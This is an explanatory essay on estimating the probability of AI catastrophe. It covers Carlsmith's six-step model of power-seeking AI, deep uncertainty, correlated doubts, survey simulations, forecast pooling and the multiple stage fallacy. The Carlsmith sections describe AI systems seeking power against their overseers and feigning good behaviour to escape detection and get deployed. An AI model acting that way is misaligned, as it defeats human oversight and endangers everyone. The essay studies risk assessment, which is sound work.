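# Deep uncertainty in multi-step estimates of AI catastrophe, and what a single probability can tell us

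## What is a multi-step catastrophe estimate, and when is its uncertainty deep?

A chain estimate is a probability of catastrophe reached by splitting the disaster into steps, estimating the probability of each step given that the earlier ones have happened, and multiplying those probabilities. Engineers use this method for reactors and spacecraft, where they can test many of the components. With artificial intelligence, most of the steps lie in the future, so every number is someone's judgement, and uncertainty about each one makes the final probability uncertain too.

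Until the second week of September 2026, only specialists argued about such figures. That week Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had just resigned from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, wrote on X that the people building AI earnestly believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's work on alignment (getting AI systems to pursue what their makers intend), replied that Coxon was right and that he personally put the chance at more than 10% within ten years. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) printed both posts, with an editors' note describing the warnings as scary and "impossible to validate or appraise".

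Coxon's post drew more than 110 million views, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026). Some readers thought Hubinger's reply was a public-relations blunder, while others saw it as an attempt to advertise through fear, since Anthropic was weeks away from a stock-market listing that could value it at $2 trillion. Part of the trouble was that inside a laboratory, as Axios explained, a 10% chance of doom can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty about an unprecedented technology. To everyone else, it sounds like Boeing's head of safety announcing a one-in-ten chance that the next generation of aircraft will end in catastrophe.

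Other commentators doubted that the number meant much. Scribner (2026) wrote in *Here's how AI could kill us all* that there is no scientific way to determine the odds, and that some people use "doom" to mean human extinction while others mean the collapse of civilisation or a loss of control. Geoffrey Hinton, the Nobel laureate who helped to invent modern neural networks, gives a figure of 10% to 20% but also says that anyone who gives such figures is making a wild guess. Hubinger called the risk from existing models low, GDN Online reported, and did not explain how a future system would wipe people out. The economist and columnist Tim Harford asked what a sensible estimate would look like. The psychologist Philip Tetlock held forecasters accountable by tying each forecast to an objective measure and waiting for its deadline. Harford (2026) observed in *The problem with P(doom)* that waiting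 is not a satisfactory way to test a forecast that everyone will die.

These complaints are about different problems. A forecaster can fix a vague event by defining it, and a missing route by writing down the steps. A chain estimate does both, but neither fix lets anyone check the forecast before the catastrophe happens or fails to happen, and the estimate should be judged with that limit in mind.

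### Credence and the multiplication rule

The aircraft comparison misleads because an aircraft's failure rate comes largely from counting and testing: so many flights, so many crashes. Nobody can count past AI extinctions. Hubinger's 10% is a credence, meaning a person's degree of belief in a claim, stated as a probability. Someone with a credence of 10% in an event should be indifferent between a ticket that pays out if it happens and a ticket that pays out if a blind draw from ten balls yields the single red one. (Extinction spoils the bet, since nobody would be left to collect, but the comparison still conveys the strength of the belief.)

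Two people can hold the same credence on very different grounds. Someone who watched an urn being filled and someone guessing at its contents may both put the chance of drawing a red ball at one in ten. So Hinton does not contradict himself when he gives a number and calls it a gut feeling. The number measures how strongly he believes something, not how good his reasons are. When the foundation Open Philanthropy sent out a report on AI risk for review, its *Alignment report reviewer questions* asked for probabilities that gave only "a loose sense of your epistemic relationship to the claim", on the ground that even a rough probability is better than words such as "plausible" or "significant risk".

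A conditional probability is the probability of one event given that another has happened. Suppose the chance of rain tomorrow is 30%, and that if it rains the organisers will call off a cricket match with probability 60%. The chance of rain and a cancelled match is then 30% × 60% = 18%. In symbols, with the vertical bar read as "given":

P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B | A)

It matters that the second factor is conditional. If the overall chance of cancellation, over wet and dry days alike, is 20%, then multiplying 30% by 20% gives 6%, a third of the right answer, because the calculation has ignored the link between rain and cancellation. The rule extends to any number of steps, provided that each factor takes all the earlier steps as having happened:

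P(A and B and C) = P(A) × P(B | A) × P(C | A and B)

Everyone in the debate accepts this rule, which is a theorem of probability, but they disagree about which steps to include and what probability to assign to each.

### Carlsmith's six steps

The best-known chain estimate for AI is Joseph Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021). Carlsmith, a philosopher, wrote it while at Open Philanthropy, and announced in late 2025 that he was joining Anthropic to help design Claude's character. In the report, he estimates the probability that AI systems humans have lost control of will cause an existential catastrophe by 2070. He takes the term "existential catastrophe" from the philosopher Toby Ord, who defines it as the destruction of humanity's long-term potential. This includes extinction, and could include a future in which people survive but have no power over what happens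 to them.

The argument is about systems that Carlsmith calls APS (Advanced, Planning and Strategically aware). These systems outperform the best humans at tasks that confer real power, such as scientific research, hacking or persuasion. They make and carry out plans using a model of the world good enough to represent the effects of gaining or losing power over people. The worry is that a system with almost any objective has a reason to acquire power, because power helps with most objectives, and that a system with the wrong objective would therefore work against the people trying to correct it.

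| Step (by 2070) | Credence, given the earlier steps | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Building APS systems becomes possible and affordable | 65% | 65% |
| 2. There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| 3. Systems that would not seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than systems that would, but that look attractive to deploy anyway | 40% | 20.8% |
| 4. Some deployed systems seek power in unintended ways and together cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 13.5% |
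| 5. This power-seeking grows until it permanently disempowers roughly all of humanity | 40% | 5.4% |
| 6. The disempowerment amounts to an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith rounds the product to about 5%. The support for the factors varies greatly in quality. For step 1 he could draw on forecasting models and expert surveys, though he notes that the experts' answers differed sharply depending on how the question was worded. For step 2 he argues that planning and awareness of the wider world are useful for many tasks that people want done, and leaves 20% for the possibility that collections of specialised tools will work just as well. For step 4 he expects smaller accidents to serve as warnings, and companies and governments to have strong reasons to avoid a trillion-dollar mistake. For step 5 he notes that a trillion dollars of damage, roughly six Hurricane Katrinas, is still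 far from the subjugation of all humanity. He says he has not thought very much about step 6.

Each probability is conditional on the steps before it. In an appendix, Carlsmith removes the step about incentives and lowers his credence in the step about alignment from 40% to 35%, because without strong incentives fewer people would find a doubtful system attractive to deploy. Quoting the 40% on its own as "the chance that alignment is hard" therefore changes its meaning.

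In May 2022, a year after releasing the report, Carlsmith raised his total to more than 10%. The note announcing the change gives no new numbers for the steps, and they can't be worked out from the total. Doubling step 3 to 80%, which would mean he had changed his mind about alignment, would give 10.3%. Becoming slightly more pessimistic about most of the steps could give nearly the same total: 80%, 80%, 50%, 70%, 50% and 95% multiply to 10.6%.

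Carlsmith also tested how far the 5% could move. In the report, low-end values for the steps give a total of about 1% and high-end values give about 40%, a factor of 40. In a reply to a reader of the draft, he gave the low end as 0.1%, which makes the range a factor of 400. His central estimate also varied between 1% and 10% with his mood and the considerations on his mind. He calls the figure "highly-unstable" and treats the instability as a reason not to rely on it. He stands behind a looser claim, that the risk is disturbingly substantive.

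Carlsmith's revised figure of more than 10% looks similar to Hubinger's, but the two figures are for different outcomes, so the two men could agree on every fact about AI and still give different numbers. Hubinger estimated the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade, without specifying how. Carlsmith's figure covers disempowerment as well as death, allows almost half a century, and excludes catastrophes in which people misuse AI systems that follow instructions.

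### Three kinds of doubt about one step

The economist Frank Knight made the classic distinction between risk and uncertainty in *Risk, Uncertainty and Profit* (1921). He used "risk" for cases in which people can calculate the odds or read them off a record, as a fire insurer does with thousands of similar houses, and "uncertainty" for cases too singular to group with others, where people can only estimate. By Knight's test, all six of Carlsmith's steps fall under uncertainty. That is correct but of limited use, because it puts a number that one more experiment might make more reliable in the same class as a number that answers a badly defined question. Step 3, on alignment, shows why a finer division helps.

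Parameter uncertainty is doubt about the numbers in a model whose structure one accepts. Someone who accepts the step exactly as Carlsmith words it can still be unsure how likely it is, and Carlsmith himself is quite unsure. Training that selects hard against visible power-seeking might remove much of it. Systems might also pretend to be better behaved than they are, which he thinks possible but rather specific, since a system must care about getting deployed and must escape detection by people who are looking for such behavior. He settles on 40%. Someone who reads the same considerations more hopefully might say 20%, which lowers the total to 2.6%. Research can inform these estimates, for instance by measuring how often trained models conceal what they are doing.

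Structural uncertainty is doubt about which steps, routes and links the model should contain. Step 3 requires that dangerous systems look attractive to deploy. But someone might release an unattractive one by accident, as Carlsmith concedes in a footnote, or build one out of scientific curiosity without a strong incentive. A system that falls short of his definition of APS might also seek power. The product of the step probabilities leaves out these cases, and changing the 40% for step 3 can't include them because they don't depend on that step. For this reason, he calls his estimate a lower bound on the risk from power-seeking AI and suggests adding a percentage point or two, though he describes this adjustment as unprincipled.

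An estimate can also leave out links between its steps. In the online discussion of *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI*, a reader Carlsmith calls Daniel objected that the chances at the later steps depend on when step 1 comes true. He argued that if APS systems arrive by 2035, there will be little time for alignment research and few warning accidents, and he put the chance of catastrophe in that case at about 50%. Even someone who gives arrival by 2035 only a 10% chance then gets 10% × 50% = 5%, which equals Carlsmith's total through 2070 and leaves nothing for the last thirty-five years. Daniel himself gave arrival by 2035 a 60% chance, which puts the risk from arrival by that date at 30%. Carlsmith agreed that checking the estimate date by date was useful, but rejected the 50%.

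That exchange mixes doubt about structure with doubt about a parameter. Carlsmith and Daniel nearly agreed on the structural question of whether to split the chain by date of arrival, but they differed widely on the probability to assign to the early branch. Carlsmith's steps 3 to 5 multiply to 40% × 65% × 40% = 10.4%, a fifth of Daniel's figure. (The comparison is rough, because the 10.4% averages over early and late arrivals and assumes strong incentives.) Another participant, Koen, argued in the other direction. He said the report's estimates probably lean towards pessimism, because it treats AI systems as black boxes that emerge from a search and overlooks work on designing systems with little incentive to seek power. Carlsmith acknowledged that he had not reviewed all of that literature, but replied that systems much cleverer than people would be hard to understand even if people had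 designed them.

The structure of the estimate is also in doubt because its terms may be unclear. Carlsmith lists confusion about concepts like planning and agency among his top candidates for how arguments of this type might mislead, and he expects experience with advanced systems to change these concepts. If "seeking power because of problems with its objectives" turns out to be a poor description of how such systems go wrong, step 3 has no right answer for research to find. He also suspects that detailed visions of the future tend to be wrong, often in ways that nobody discussing them had considered.

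Uncertainty is deep when people do not know, or cannot agree on, the model, the probabilities or the value of the outcomes. *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years* (2003), a RAND Corporation study of long-term policy by Robert Lempert, Steven Popper and Steven Bankes, sets out this definition. Parameter and structural uncertainty differ in which part of the model is in doubt, while depth depends on whether the people concerned have any way to resolve the doubt. An insurer may be unsure of the fire rate in a new suburb, but this uncertainty is not deep, because everyone accepts the model and a few years of claims will show the rate.

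By this definition step 3 is deeply uncertain, because informed people propose different models of how an AI system comes to seek power, and those who share a model still give very different numbers. Disagreement alone doesn't prove deep uncertainty, since one party may have missed something, but disagreement that persists after argument is stronger evidence. After a full round of replies, Carlsmith listed four points on which he and Daniel still differed: how hard alignment is, how tempting an unsafe system would be to deploy, whether an early arrival implies a fast one, and how well humanity would respond. Evidence on the last two will come mainly from the events themselves, too late to help forecast them.

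The definition's remaining clause, about the value of outcomes, applies to step 6. Carlsmith's 95% is partly a forecast and partly a moral judgement, because it depends on how good a future run by machines would be. He mentions the view that intelligent systems will converge on good aims on their own, which he is inclined to doubt, and the possibility that the systems that displace people might be conscious and happy, which he leaves largely unexplored. Someone more optimistic about either could fully accept steps 1 to 5 and still reject his overall estimate, and no laboratory result would show that they were wrong.

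Uncertainty can be more or less deep, and even deep uncertainty does not justify setting a probability to zero. For step 1, Carlsmith thinks a credence below 10% would be "weirdly confident", and he denies that the difficulty of forecasting justifies assuming a very low probability. People who build, fund or regulate AI act on some view of its future, whether or not they state a probability. Harford accepts that there are serious conversations to have about preventing AI from killing everyone, but doubts that exchanging estimates is a good way to begin them.

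The case raises three questions. The first is how an analyst should represent uncertainty that runs through every step of an estimate. Carlsmith expressed his doubt in at least three ways (a point estimate, a range from low-end and high-end values, and a confession about his moods), and they give very different impressions. The second is whether the single figure of 5% gives a reader or a government any information that the range does not, if the honest range runs from 1% or less up to 40%. The third is whether a good record on forecasts whose outcomes are already known is evidence of good judgement on a forecast of this kind. Carlsmith and his critics could not persuade one another, so it is natural to look for outside evidence about whose judgement to prefer.

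## How does doubt about each step carry through to the total?

Carlsmith multiplied six probabilities and was unsure of each. The uncertainty in the total depends partly on how uncertain each probability is, but much more on whether the six uncertainties are correlated. The arithmetic is easiest to follow in an example unrelated to AI.

A burglar has to get through six locked doors to reach a safe. He has a 20% chance of opening a sound lock and is certain to get through a broken one. The householder thinks each lock is as likely to be broken as sound, so her credence that he will get through any one door is the average of 20% and 100%, which is 60%. Her credence that he will reach the safe also depends on where the locks came from.

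### Six separate doubts

Suppose six different makers supplied the locks, so that the burglar can learn nothing about one lock from the others. The mean of a product of independent quantities is the product of their means, so her chance is 0.6⁶, or 4.7%. Someone who forgot about the uncertainty and used 60% for each door would get the same answer.

The 4.7% is an average over 64 equally likely combinations of sound and broken locks, and the combinations differ enormously.

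| Sound locks | Combinations out of 64 | Burglar's chance of reaching the safe | Contribution to the mean (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 100% | 1.56 |
| 1 | 6 | 20% | 1.88 |
| 2 | 15 | 4% | 0.94 |
| 3 | 20 | 0.8% | 0.25 |
| 4 | 15 | 0.16% | 0.04 |
| 5 | 6 | 0.032% | 0.003 |
| 6 | 1 | 0.0064% | 0.0001 |

The median is 0.8%, with as many combinations above it as below. That is about a sixth of the mean, 4.7%, and the burglar's chance is lower than the mean in 57 of the 64 combinations. The combination in which every lock is broken contributes a third of the mean, and the six combinations with only one sound lock contribute another two-fifths.

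The mean is so far above the median because each sound lock divides the burglar's chance by five. In the typical house, which has three sound locks, one more broken lock would raise his chance by 3.2 percentage points, while one more sound lock would lower it by only 0.64. An extra broken lock therefore moves the mean more than an extra sound one.

Independent doubts also partly cancel. The householder is unsure of each door by a factor of five, so with six doors the highest total in the table is 15,625 times the lowest. But the house rarely has six good locks or six bad ones. Fifty of the 64 combinations of good and bad locks give totals between 0.16% and 4%, a factor of 25.

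### One shared doubt

Now suppose that all six locks came from one factory batch, which is equally likely to be sound or defective. If it is defective, the burglar is certain to get through all six doors, and if it is sound, his chance is 0.0064%. His overall chance is about 50%, more than ten times what it was, although the householder still gives him a 60% chance at each door taken alone.

The difference comes from covariance, which measures how far two quantities move together. To find it, take the amount by which each quantity departs from its own mean, multiply the two departures, and average the result over all the possibilities. For any two uncertain quantities X and Y, writing E for the mean:

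E(XY) = E(X) × E(Y) + Cov(X, Y)

Each door's probability is either 0.4 above or 0.4 below its mean of 0.6. If the locks share a batch, the two probabilities are both above their mean or both below it. The product of their differences from the mean is then always 0.16, so the covariance is 0.16 and the chance of getting through both doors is 0.36 + 0.16 = 52%. If the locks have separate makers, products of +0.16 and −0.16 are equally likely, so the covariance is zero and the chance is 36%. If one lock were sound exactly when the other was broken, the covariance would be −0.16 and the chance would be 20%.

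We can add a third door by treating the first two as a single quantity that is either 1 or 0.04. Its mean is 0.52, and both values are 0.48 away from the mean. The formula gives 0.52 × 0.6 + 0.48 × 0.4 = 50.4%. Repeating this for the remaining doors gives the following totals.

| Doors passed | Separate makers | One batch |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 60% |
| 2 | 36% | 52% |
| 3 | 21.6% | 50.4% |
| 4 | 13.0% | 50.1% |
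| 5 | 7.8% | 50.0% |
| 6 | 4.7% | 50.0% |

With one batch, the doors after the second add almost no protection. (A householder who hears the first door give way should also think worse of the other five, which someone who multiplies six separate 60% figures has not done.)

A possible common cause matters even if the householder isn't sure of it. If she thinks there is a 10% chance that the locks share a batch, the burglar's chance is 10% × 50% + 90% × 4.7% = 9.2%, nearly double the 4.7% for independent locks. This small doubt about whether the locks are independent raises the total as much as a large change in the probabilities of the steps would.

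Engineers and health economists know this problem well. *Correlated Boolean Operators for Uncertainty Logic* (2022) calculates the chance that a pressure tank will fail from the chances that its parts will, and finds that assumptions about dependence strongly affect the answer. The failures themselves can be dependent, and so can an analyst's errors about how likely they are. The locks example involves the second kind of dependence. Analysts often assume independence because they estimated the inputs separately or took them from different data. *Probability Bound Analysis for Dependence Uncertainty in Risk and Decision Models* (2026) argues that independence is a substantive claim about the world and should not be a convenient default.

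In a chain estimate for AI, some doubts affect several steps at once. If it is very hard to give AI systems the aims their makers intend, then dangerous systems are more likely to be built, more likely to seek power once deployed, and perhaps harder to correct afterwards. Those links raise the mean. Other links could lower it. If the danger is large and visible, companies and governments may act sooner, so that a high probability at one step goes with a low one at another. Nobody has measured the net effect, but assuming it is exactly zero is as much a guess as any of the six numbers.

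### An empty galaxy

The best-known example of how doubt about the steps can overturn a conclusion comes from astronomy. In 1950 the physicist Enrico Fermi asked his colleagues why, with so many stars in the galaxy, nobody had seen any sign of other civilisations. Estimates of how many there should be usually rely on the Drake equation, which multiplies seven factors, including the rate at which stars form, the fraction of planets that develop life and how long a civilisation stays detectable. Multiplying a best guess for each factor often gives a large number, which makes the lack of any sign of them seem paradoxical.

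Sandberg, Drexler and Ord (2018) argued in *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox* that the paradox comes from using best guesses. In their toy example, the chance that intelligent life arises at a given star is the product of nine independent factors, each equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 0.2. The best guess for each factor is 0.1, and multiplying the nine best guesses gives a chance of one in a billion. In a galaxy of 100 billion stars, we would then expect 100 to have intelligent life, and the chance that none did would be 3.7 × 10⁻⁴⁴.

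Next they let the factors vary. In a Monte Carlo simulation, a computer picks a random value for each factor from its range, multiplies the nine values, works out the chance that the galaxy is empty, and repeats. Averaged over many rounds, the chance of an empty galaxy is 21.45%. The mean is still 100 inhabited stars, as the rule for independent quantities requires. But the median is only about nine, and a fair number of rounds produce a chance per star so low that the galaxy is probably empty.

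"Dissolving the Fermi Paradox" estimated ranges for the factors in the Drake equation in two ways. The first method gathered the values that other scientists had published for each factor, drew one per factor at random, multiplied them, and repeated this many times. The resulting estimates had a mean of 53 million civilisations and a median of 100, and 30% of them were below one. The second method used the authors' own judgement of the scientific uncertainty. It gave a mean of 27 million, a median of 0.32, and a 52% chance of fewer than one civilisation.

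Most of the spread in the second version comes from how often life starts on a suitable planet. Nobody knows this rate, and Sandberg and colleagues gave it a standard deviation of 50 orders of magnitude. Even with every other factor fixed at the most optimistic published value, the chance of fewer than one civilisation is 41%. They treated the factors as uncorrelated, but acknowledged that Olle Häggström and Vilhelm Verendel had shown that enough correlation would affect a related argument. They checked two possible sources of correlation, life spreading between planets and gamma-ray bursts, and found the effect modest.

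This result does not carry over to AI. Honest uncertainty does not make catastrophe less likely in the same way, because the two questions have a different form. Fermi's question is whether at least one of many billions of trials succeeded. Suppose a galaxy is equally likely to have conditions that produce no civilisations and conditions that produce about 200. The mean is 100, but the chance of an empty galaxy is 50%. A chain estimate of catastrophe is about a single trial, like the burglar's one attempt. His chance of reaching the safe is exactly the mean of the chances he might have, which is 4.7% or 50% depending on the locks. Spreading out the values around the same mean does not change that chance.

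### The same method applied to AI

Alex Bates, a health economist who posts online as Froolow, applied the random-drawing method to AI in *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk* (2022). The essay was an entry in a contest run by the Future Fund, a charitable foundation offering prizes for arguments that would change its views. The fund put the chance of catastrophe at 15% if artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly a system as capable as people at most tasks) is developed, and said that lowering this estimate to 3% would be a major change.

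Bates surveyed 42 people recruited through websites whose readers are interested in AI risk, 14 of whom described themselves as experts to some degree. Bates adapted Carlsmith's steps by asking respondents to assume that someone builds AGI, dropping the 2070 deadline, and adding a separate estimate of the chance that nobody deliberately orders the system to do something catastrophic. The average answers ranged from 57.0%, for the system's power growing until it disempowers humanity, to 97.2%, for strong incentives to build and use AGI. The six averages multiply to 18.7%.

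The computer then assembled 5,000 synthetic chains. For each step in a chain, it drew one respondent's answer at random, so a single chain might combine six people's opinions. About half the chains had a total below 3%, and about one in twenty had a total of 50% or more. The arithmetic mean of the 5,000 totals was close to 9.65%. The headline figure of 1.6% was a different kind of average, the geometric mean of odds.

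The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it does not happen, so 50% is odds of 1 and 10% is odds of 1/9. The geometric mean of two odds is the square root of their product, which here is 1/3, or a probability of 25%. (For three odds, it is the cube root of their product, and so on.) The arithmetic mean of 50% and 10% is 30%. The two averages are close when the probabilities are near the middle of the scale and differ more when some are near 0% or 100%.

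Bates concluded that people who worry about AI risk overestimate it by almost a factor of ten because they fail to see how often a chain of uncertain steps contains at least one weak step. We can test how much of the drop from 18.7% to 1.6% comes from that effect.

Part of the drop comes only from using a different kind of average. The six figures that multiply to 18.7% were geometric means of odds, and answers close to 100% had pulled several of them up. Multiplying the six arithmetic means gives 9.74%, which matches the mean of the 5,000 chains apart from chance and a few missing answers. A reader of the essay pointed out that the two had to match, because when the steps are drawn independently, the mean of the products is the product of the means. The mean could therefore be calculated without the simulation, which adds only the spread of the totals.

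Another part comes from mixing different respondents' answers. A second reader imagined two people, one who gives 10% to each of the six steps and one who gives 99%. The first person's total is one in a million and the second's is 94%, so their average is 47%. If a computer instead picks one of their answers at random for each step, each step averages 54.5% and the average total falls to 2.6%. Neither person believes anything like 2.6%. Picking this way treats one disagreement about whether AI is dangerous as six unrelated disagreements.

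The survey allows a direct check, since each respondent's own six answers can be multiplied without any mixing.

| How the totals were formed | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean of odds |
|---|---|---|
| 5,000 chains mixing different people's answers | 9.65% | 1.6% |
| Each respondent's own answers multiplied | 17.3% | 2.3% |

Respondents who were pessimistic about one step tended to be pessimistic about others, and the mixing removed that correlation. By the covariance formula, this explains the gap between 17.3% and the simulated mean of about 9.7%, a gap nearly as large as the simulated mean itself. With the correlation restored, the arithmetic mean is 17.3%, close to the 18.7% that the simulation was supposed to correct.

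The low answers show how this happened. A single step below 10% keeps the total below 10%, whatever the other five steps are. Ten of the 42 respondents gave at least one answer that low, so fewer than a quarter of the original chains contain one. Together they gave nineteen such answers, ten of which came from three people. Shuffling spreads these answers more evenly, so more than a third of the synthetic chains contain at least one.

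Bates called independence the most likely place for a critical flaw, and published a table showing more positive correlation between answers than chance would produce, mostly involving the alignment step. He thought mixing might have cut the result by about half, which he considered acceptable when the uncertainty already spans an order of magnitude. His argument gives reasonable support to the rough shape of the distribution, since even without mixing the geometric mean of odds is 2.3%, below the fund's threshold of 3%, but it gives little support to any claim about the mean.

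Someone may give six low answers because of a single view about how AI systems work. If that view has a real chance of being right, all six answers may be right together, and shuffling the answers removes this link between them. Perhaps some of the correlation instead comes from respondents who are optimists by temperament and shade every answer down regardless of the question, which would be a reason to treat it as a defect and remove it.

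The 1.6% also depends heavily on the most extreme answers. Dropping the highest and lowest tenth of the answers to each question raised the geometric mean of odds to about 7%.

### Betting on your own uncertainty

With the correlation restored, the survey still yields either 17.3% or 2.3%, depending on the type of average. Which type to use depends on what the numbers being averaged represent.

In the first case, they stand for one person's uncertainty about a single event. One of Bates's readers proposed a game with two coins, in which the player wins only if both land heads. One coin is fair. The other is biased, and is equally likely to be one that lands heads 2% of the time or one that does so 98% of the time. The chance of winning is therefore either 1% or 49%, and the player can't tell which. A win pays $80 and a loss costs $20, so the game is worth playing if the chance of winning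 is above 20%.

The arithmetic mean of 1% and 49% is 25%. The geometric mean of their odds, 1/99 and 49/51, is 0.0985, which corresponds to a probability of 9.0%. Playing is worthwhile at 25% but not at 9.0%.

In a hundred such games, each with a freshly chosen biased coin, about fifty offer a 1% chance of winning and together yield half a win on average. The other fifty offer a 49% chance and yield 24.5 wins. The player therefore wins 25 of the hundred games and gains $5 a game on average. Anyone who relied on the 9% figure would expect to lose $11 a game and would turn down a good bet. Only the arithmetic mean of the two probabilities correctly predicts how often the player wins, because the expected number of wins is proportional to the probability.

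A credence in a single event therefore has to be the arithmetic mean of the values one thinks its probability might take. The same reasoning shows that Bates's headline figure of 1.6% conflicts with his own distribution. Another reader observed that the risk was above 35% in 7.6% of the simulated worlds. Those worlds alone contribute at least 7.6% × 35% = 2.7% to the overall chance of catastrophe, which is more than 1.6%.

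The geometric mean of odds fails in the burglar's case. One combination in 64 gives him a 100% chance, which means infinite odds, and a geometric mean that includes an infinite value is itself infinite. This method would therefore make the burglary certain, whether there were separate makers or one batch. Bates avoided this problem by changing answers of 100% to 99% and answers of 0% to 1%. He acknowledged the odd effect that an answer of 99.9% then counted as more certain than an answer of 100%.

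Bates cared more about the distribution than about any single average, and he preferred to say that we probably live in a world where the risk is below 3%. To interpret that claim, we need to know what makes one world different from another. We can describe tomorrow's toss of a fair coin as having a 50% chance of heads in every possible world, or as having no chance of heads in half of them and being certain to land heads in the rest. Both descriptions give the same credence, but they give very different counts of "low-risk" worlds. With the locks, a locksmith could settle the matter by taking them apart. In the 5,000 chains, low-risk and high-risk worlds differ only in whose answers the computer happened to draw. The simulation is built on the assumption that the possibilities divide into such worlds, so it cannot show that they do. Bates's advice to spend more on finding out which kind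 of world we are in is sensible if some discoverable fact, such as how well people could contain a hostile system, really does divide them.

### Pooling other people's forecasts

The case for using the geometric mean is much stronger when we combine several people's forecasts into one, which is called pooling, because each forecast may reflect evidence that the others lack.

Eric Neyman's thesis, *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024), illustrates this with a monster hiding under one of three beds. One expert looks under the first bed, sees nothing, and splits nearly all her probability between the other two. A second expert does the same after looking under the second bed. Anyone who hears from both should be fairly sure that the monster is under the third. An arithmetic mean gives that bed only 49.98%, the probability each expert gave it. A geometric mean, rescaled so that the three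 probabilities add to 100%, comes much closer to the right answer, because a near-zero probability from either expert nearly rules a bed out.

Pettigrew and Weisberg, in *Geometric Pooling*, give an example with less decisive evidence. Two people start with the same open mind about a coin's bias. Each tosses it 100 times, and one sees 70 heads while the other sees 30. Someone with both records would conclude that the coin is close to fair. But the arithmetic mean of their opinions about the bias has two humps, one near 70% and one near 30%, with very little in between. The geometric mean has a single hump at 50%. It is exactly the opinion they would hold after seeing 50 heads in 100 tosses, so it is centred in the right place but reflects only half as much evidence as the 200 tosses provide.

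The right average depends on whether one is pooling predictions of an event or beliefs about the process behind it. In the same example, suppose the two people want only the chance that the next toss lands heads. Pettigrew and Weisberg proved that, for equal samples and a broad family of starting opinions, the arithmetic mean of the two people's predictions agrees exactly with the geometric pool of their opinions about the bias.

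Tammet, Järv and Draheim (2026), in *Every pooling rule has its world*, worked out the general conditions under which different pooling rules are correct. The arithmetic mean is correct when exactly one of several alternative cases applies and each number is the probability in one of those cases. The geometric mean of odds is correct when, for instance, both forecasters are repeating the same evidence, or when both distort the log odds (the logarithm of the odds) by the same factor. Multiplying the odds is correct when the forecasters have independent evidence and started from even odds. Given reports of 30% and 80%, these rules return 55%, 57% and 63%. All three are above 50%, so checking only whether a forecast falls on the right side of 50% would not reveal the difference.

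Some people also defend the arithmetic mean for pooling. The forum post *Average probabilities, not log odds* describes three experts and three events, exactly one of which must happen. Each expert gives 50% to a different event and 25% to each of the other two. By symmetry, the pooled probability of each event should be a third, but the geometric mean of odds gives 32.5% for each, so the three don't add up to 100%. Rescaling them fixes this, but then the answer for the first event depends on whether anyone asked about the other two. The post also objects that log odds have no upper or lower limit, so one careless expert can bring the pooled probability arbitrarily close to zero by reporting a small enough number.

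The same post acknowledges that sometimes neither average works. Suppose two experts each report 25% based on independent evidence. If both started from 50%, each found evidence against the event, and a listener who combines their evidence should arrive at 10%. If both started from 10%, each found evidence for the event, and the listener should arrive at 50%. The reports are identical in both cases, so a formula that uses only the reports cannot give the right answer in both.

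In replies to the post, experienced forecasters said that averaging log odds, which is equivalent to taking the geometric mean of odds, does better in practice. On 847 resolved questions from the forecasting site Metaculus, with recent forecasts given more weight, the geometric mean of odds was slightly more accurate, with an average squared error of 0.116 compared with 0.122 for the arithmetic mean. This is useful evidence about crowds who see much of the same news and update often. It has less bearing on a question like AI catastrophe, where forecasters differ about how the world works and at most one of their accounts can be right. Tammet and colleagues find that the arithmetic mean is correct in that situation.

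Bates's 5,000 chains fit neither description well. They are not forecasts, since nobody holds the combinations of opinions that the computer assembled, so the reasons for pooling forecasts geometrically do not apply. If the chains represent possible states of the world, the arithmetic mean is appropriate. The 42 respondents are forecasters, and one could reasonably pool their totals by the geometric mean of odds, which gives 2.3%. But Bates had also asked the same people directly for the chance that an out-of-control AGI causes a catastrophe, without any steps. The geometric mean of odds for those answers was 23.2%, about ten times as high.

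## Does splitting a catastrophe into steps make the answer too low?

When Bates asked respondents directly for the chance of catastrophe, they gave a far higher figure than he got by multiplying their answers for six steps. Many critics of chain estimates would expect this, because they think splitting any event into steps lowers the estimate. Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers on AI risk, named this supposed mistake in *the multiple stage fallacy*, using an example from American politics.

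In August 2015 the statistician Nate Silver listed six stages that Donald Trump would have to survive to win the Republican nomination for president, and gave him about a 50% chance of surviving each. Multiplying six 50% chances gives about 1.6%, and Silver put Trump's chances at 2%. By late March 2016 Trump had passed four of the stages. Silver's figures then implied a 25% chance of passing the last two, while prices on prediction markets, where people bet on events, implied about a 75% chance that he would win the nomination.

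Trump's win proves little by itself, since events with a 2% chance sometimes happen. Arbital's *Multiple stage fallacy*, an encyclopedia-style version of the argument, accepts that a low number may have been reasonable in advance. The gap between 25% and 75% is better evidence, because it tests what Silver expected once Trump had won the early stages. The test is imperfect because traders in March knew how large Trump's wins had been and which rivals were left, whereas Silver based his last two figures only on the assumption that Trump had got through.

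Yudkowsky argues that splitting a catastrophe into steps makes the estimate too low for three reasons. People do not revise their beliefs enough when they imagine that the early steps have happened. They leave out other routes to the same outcome. They also avoid probabilities close to 0% or 100%, so every extra step lowers the final estimate.

### Failing to update

Suppose that a disaster requires six steps, and that an assessor thinks two worlds are equally likely. In the dangerous world all six steps are certain, and in the safe world each has a 20% chance. The chance of all six steps is 50%, as it was for the householder whose six locks came from one batch. Each step that happens is evidence for the dangerous world. After the first step, the assessor's probability for that world should rise from 50% to 0.5/0.6, or 83.3%. The chance of the next step is then 83.3% × 100% + 16.7% × 20%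 = 86.7%.

| Step | Credence in the dangerous world beforehand | Probability of the step, given the earlier ones |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 60% |
| 2 | 83.3% | 86.7% |
| 3 | 96.2% | 96.9% |
| 4 | 99.2% | 99.4% |
| 5 | 99.84% | 99.87% |
| 6 | 99.97% | 99.97% |

The probabilities in the last column multiply to 50%. An assessor who writes down 60% six times gets 4.7%, and may never notice the mistake, because 60% is the right probability for each step taken alone. Someone who updates correctly at first but refuses to go above 90%, for fear of sounding overconfident, gets 34%.

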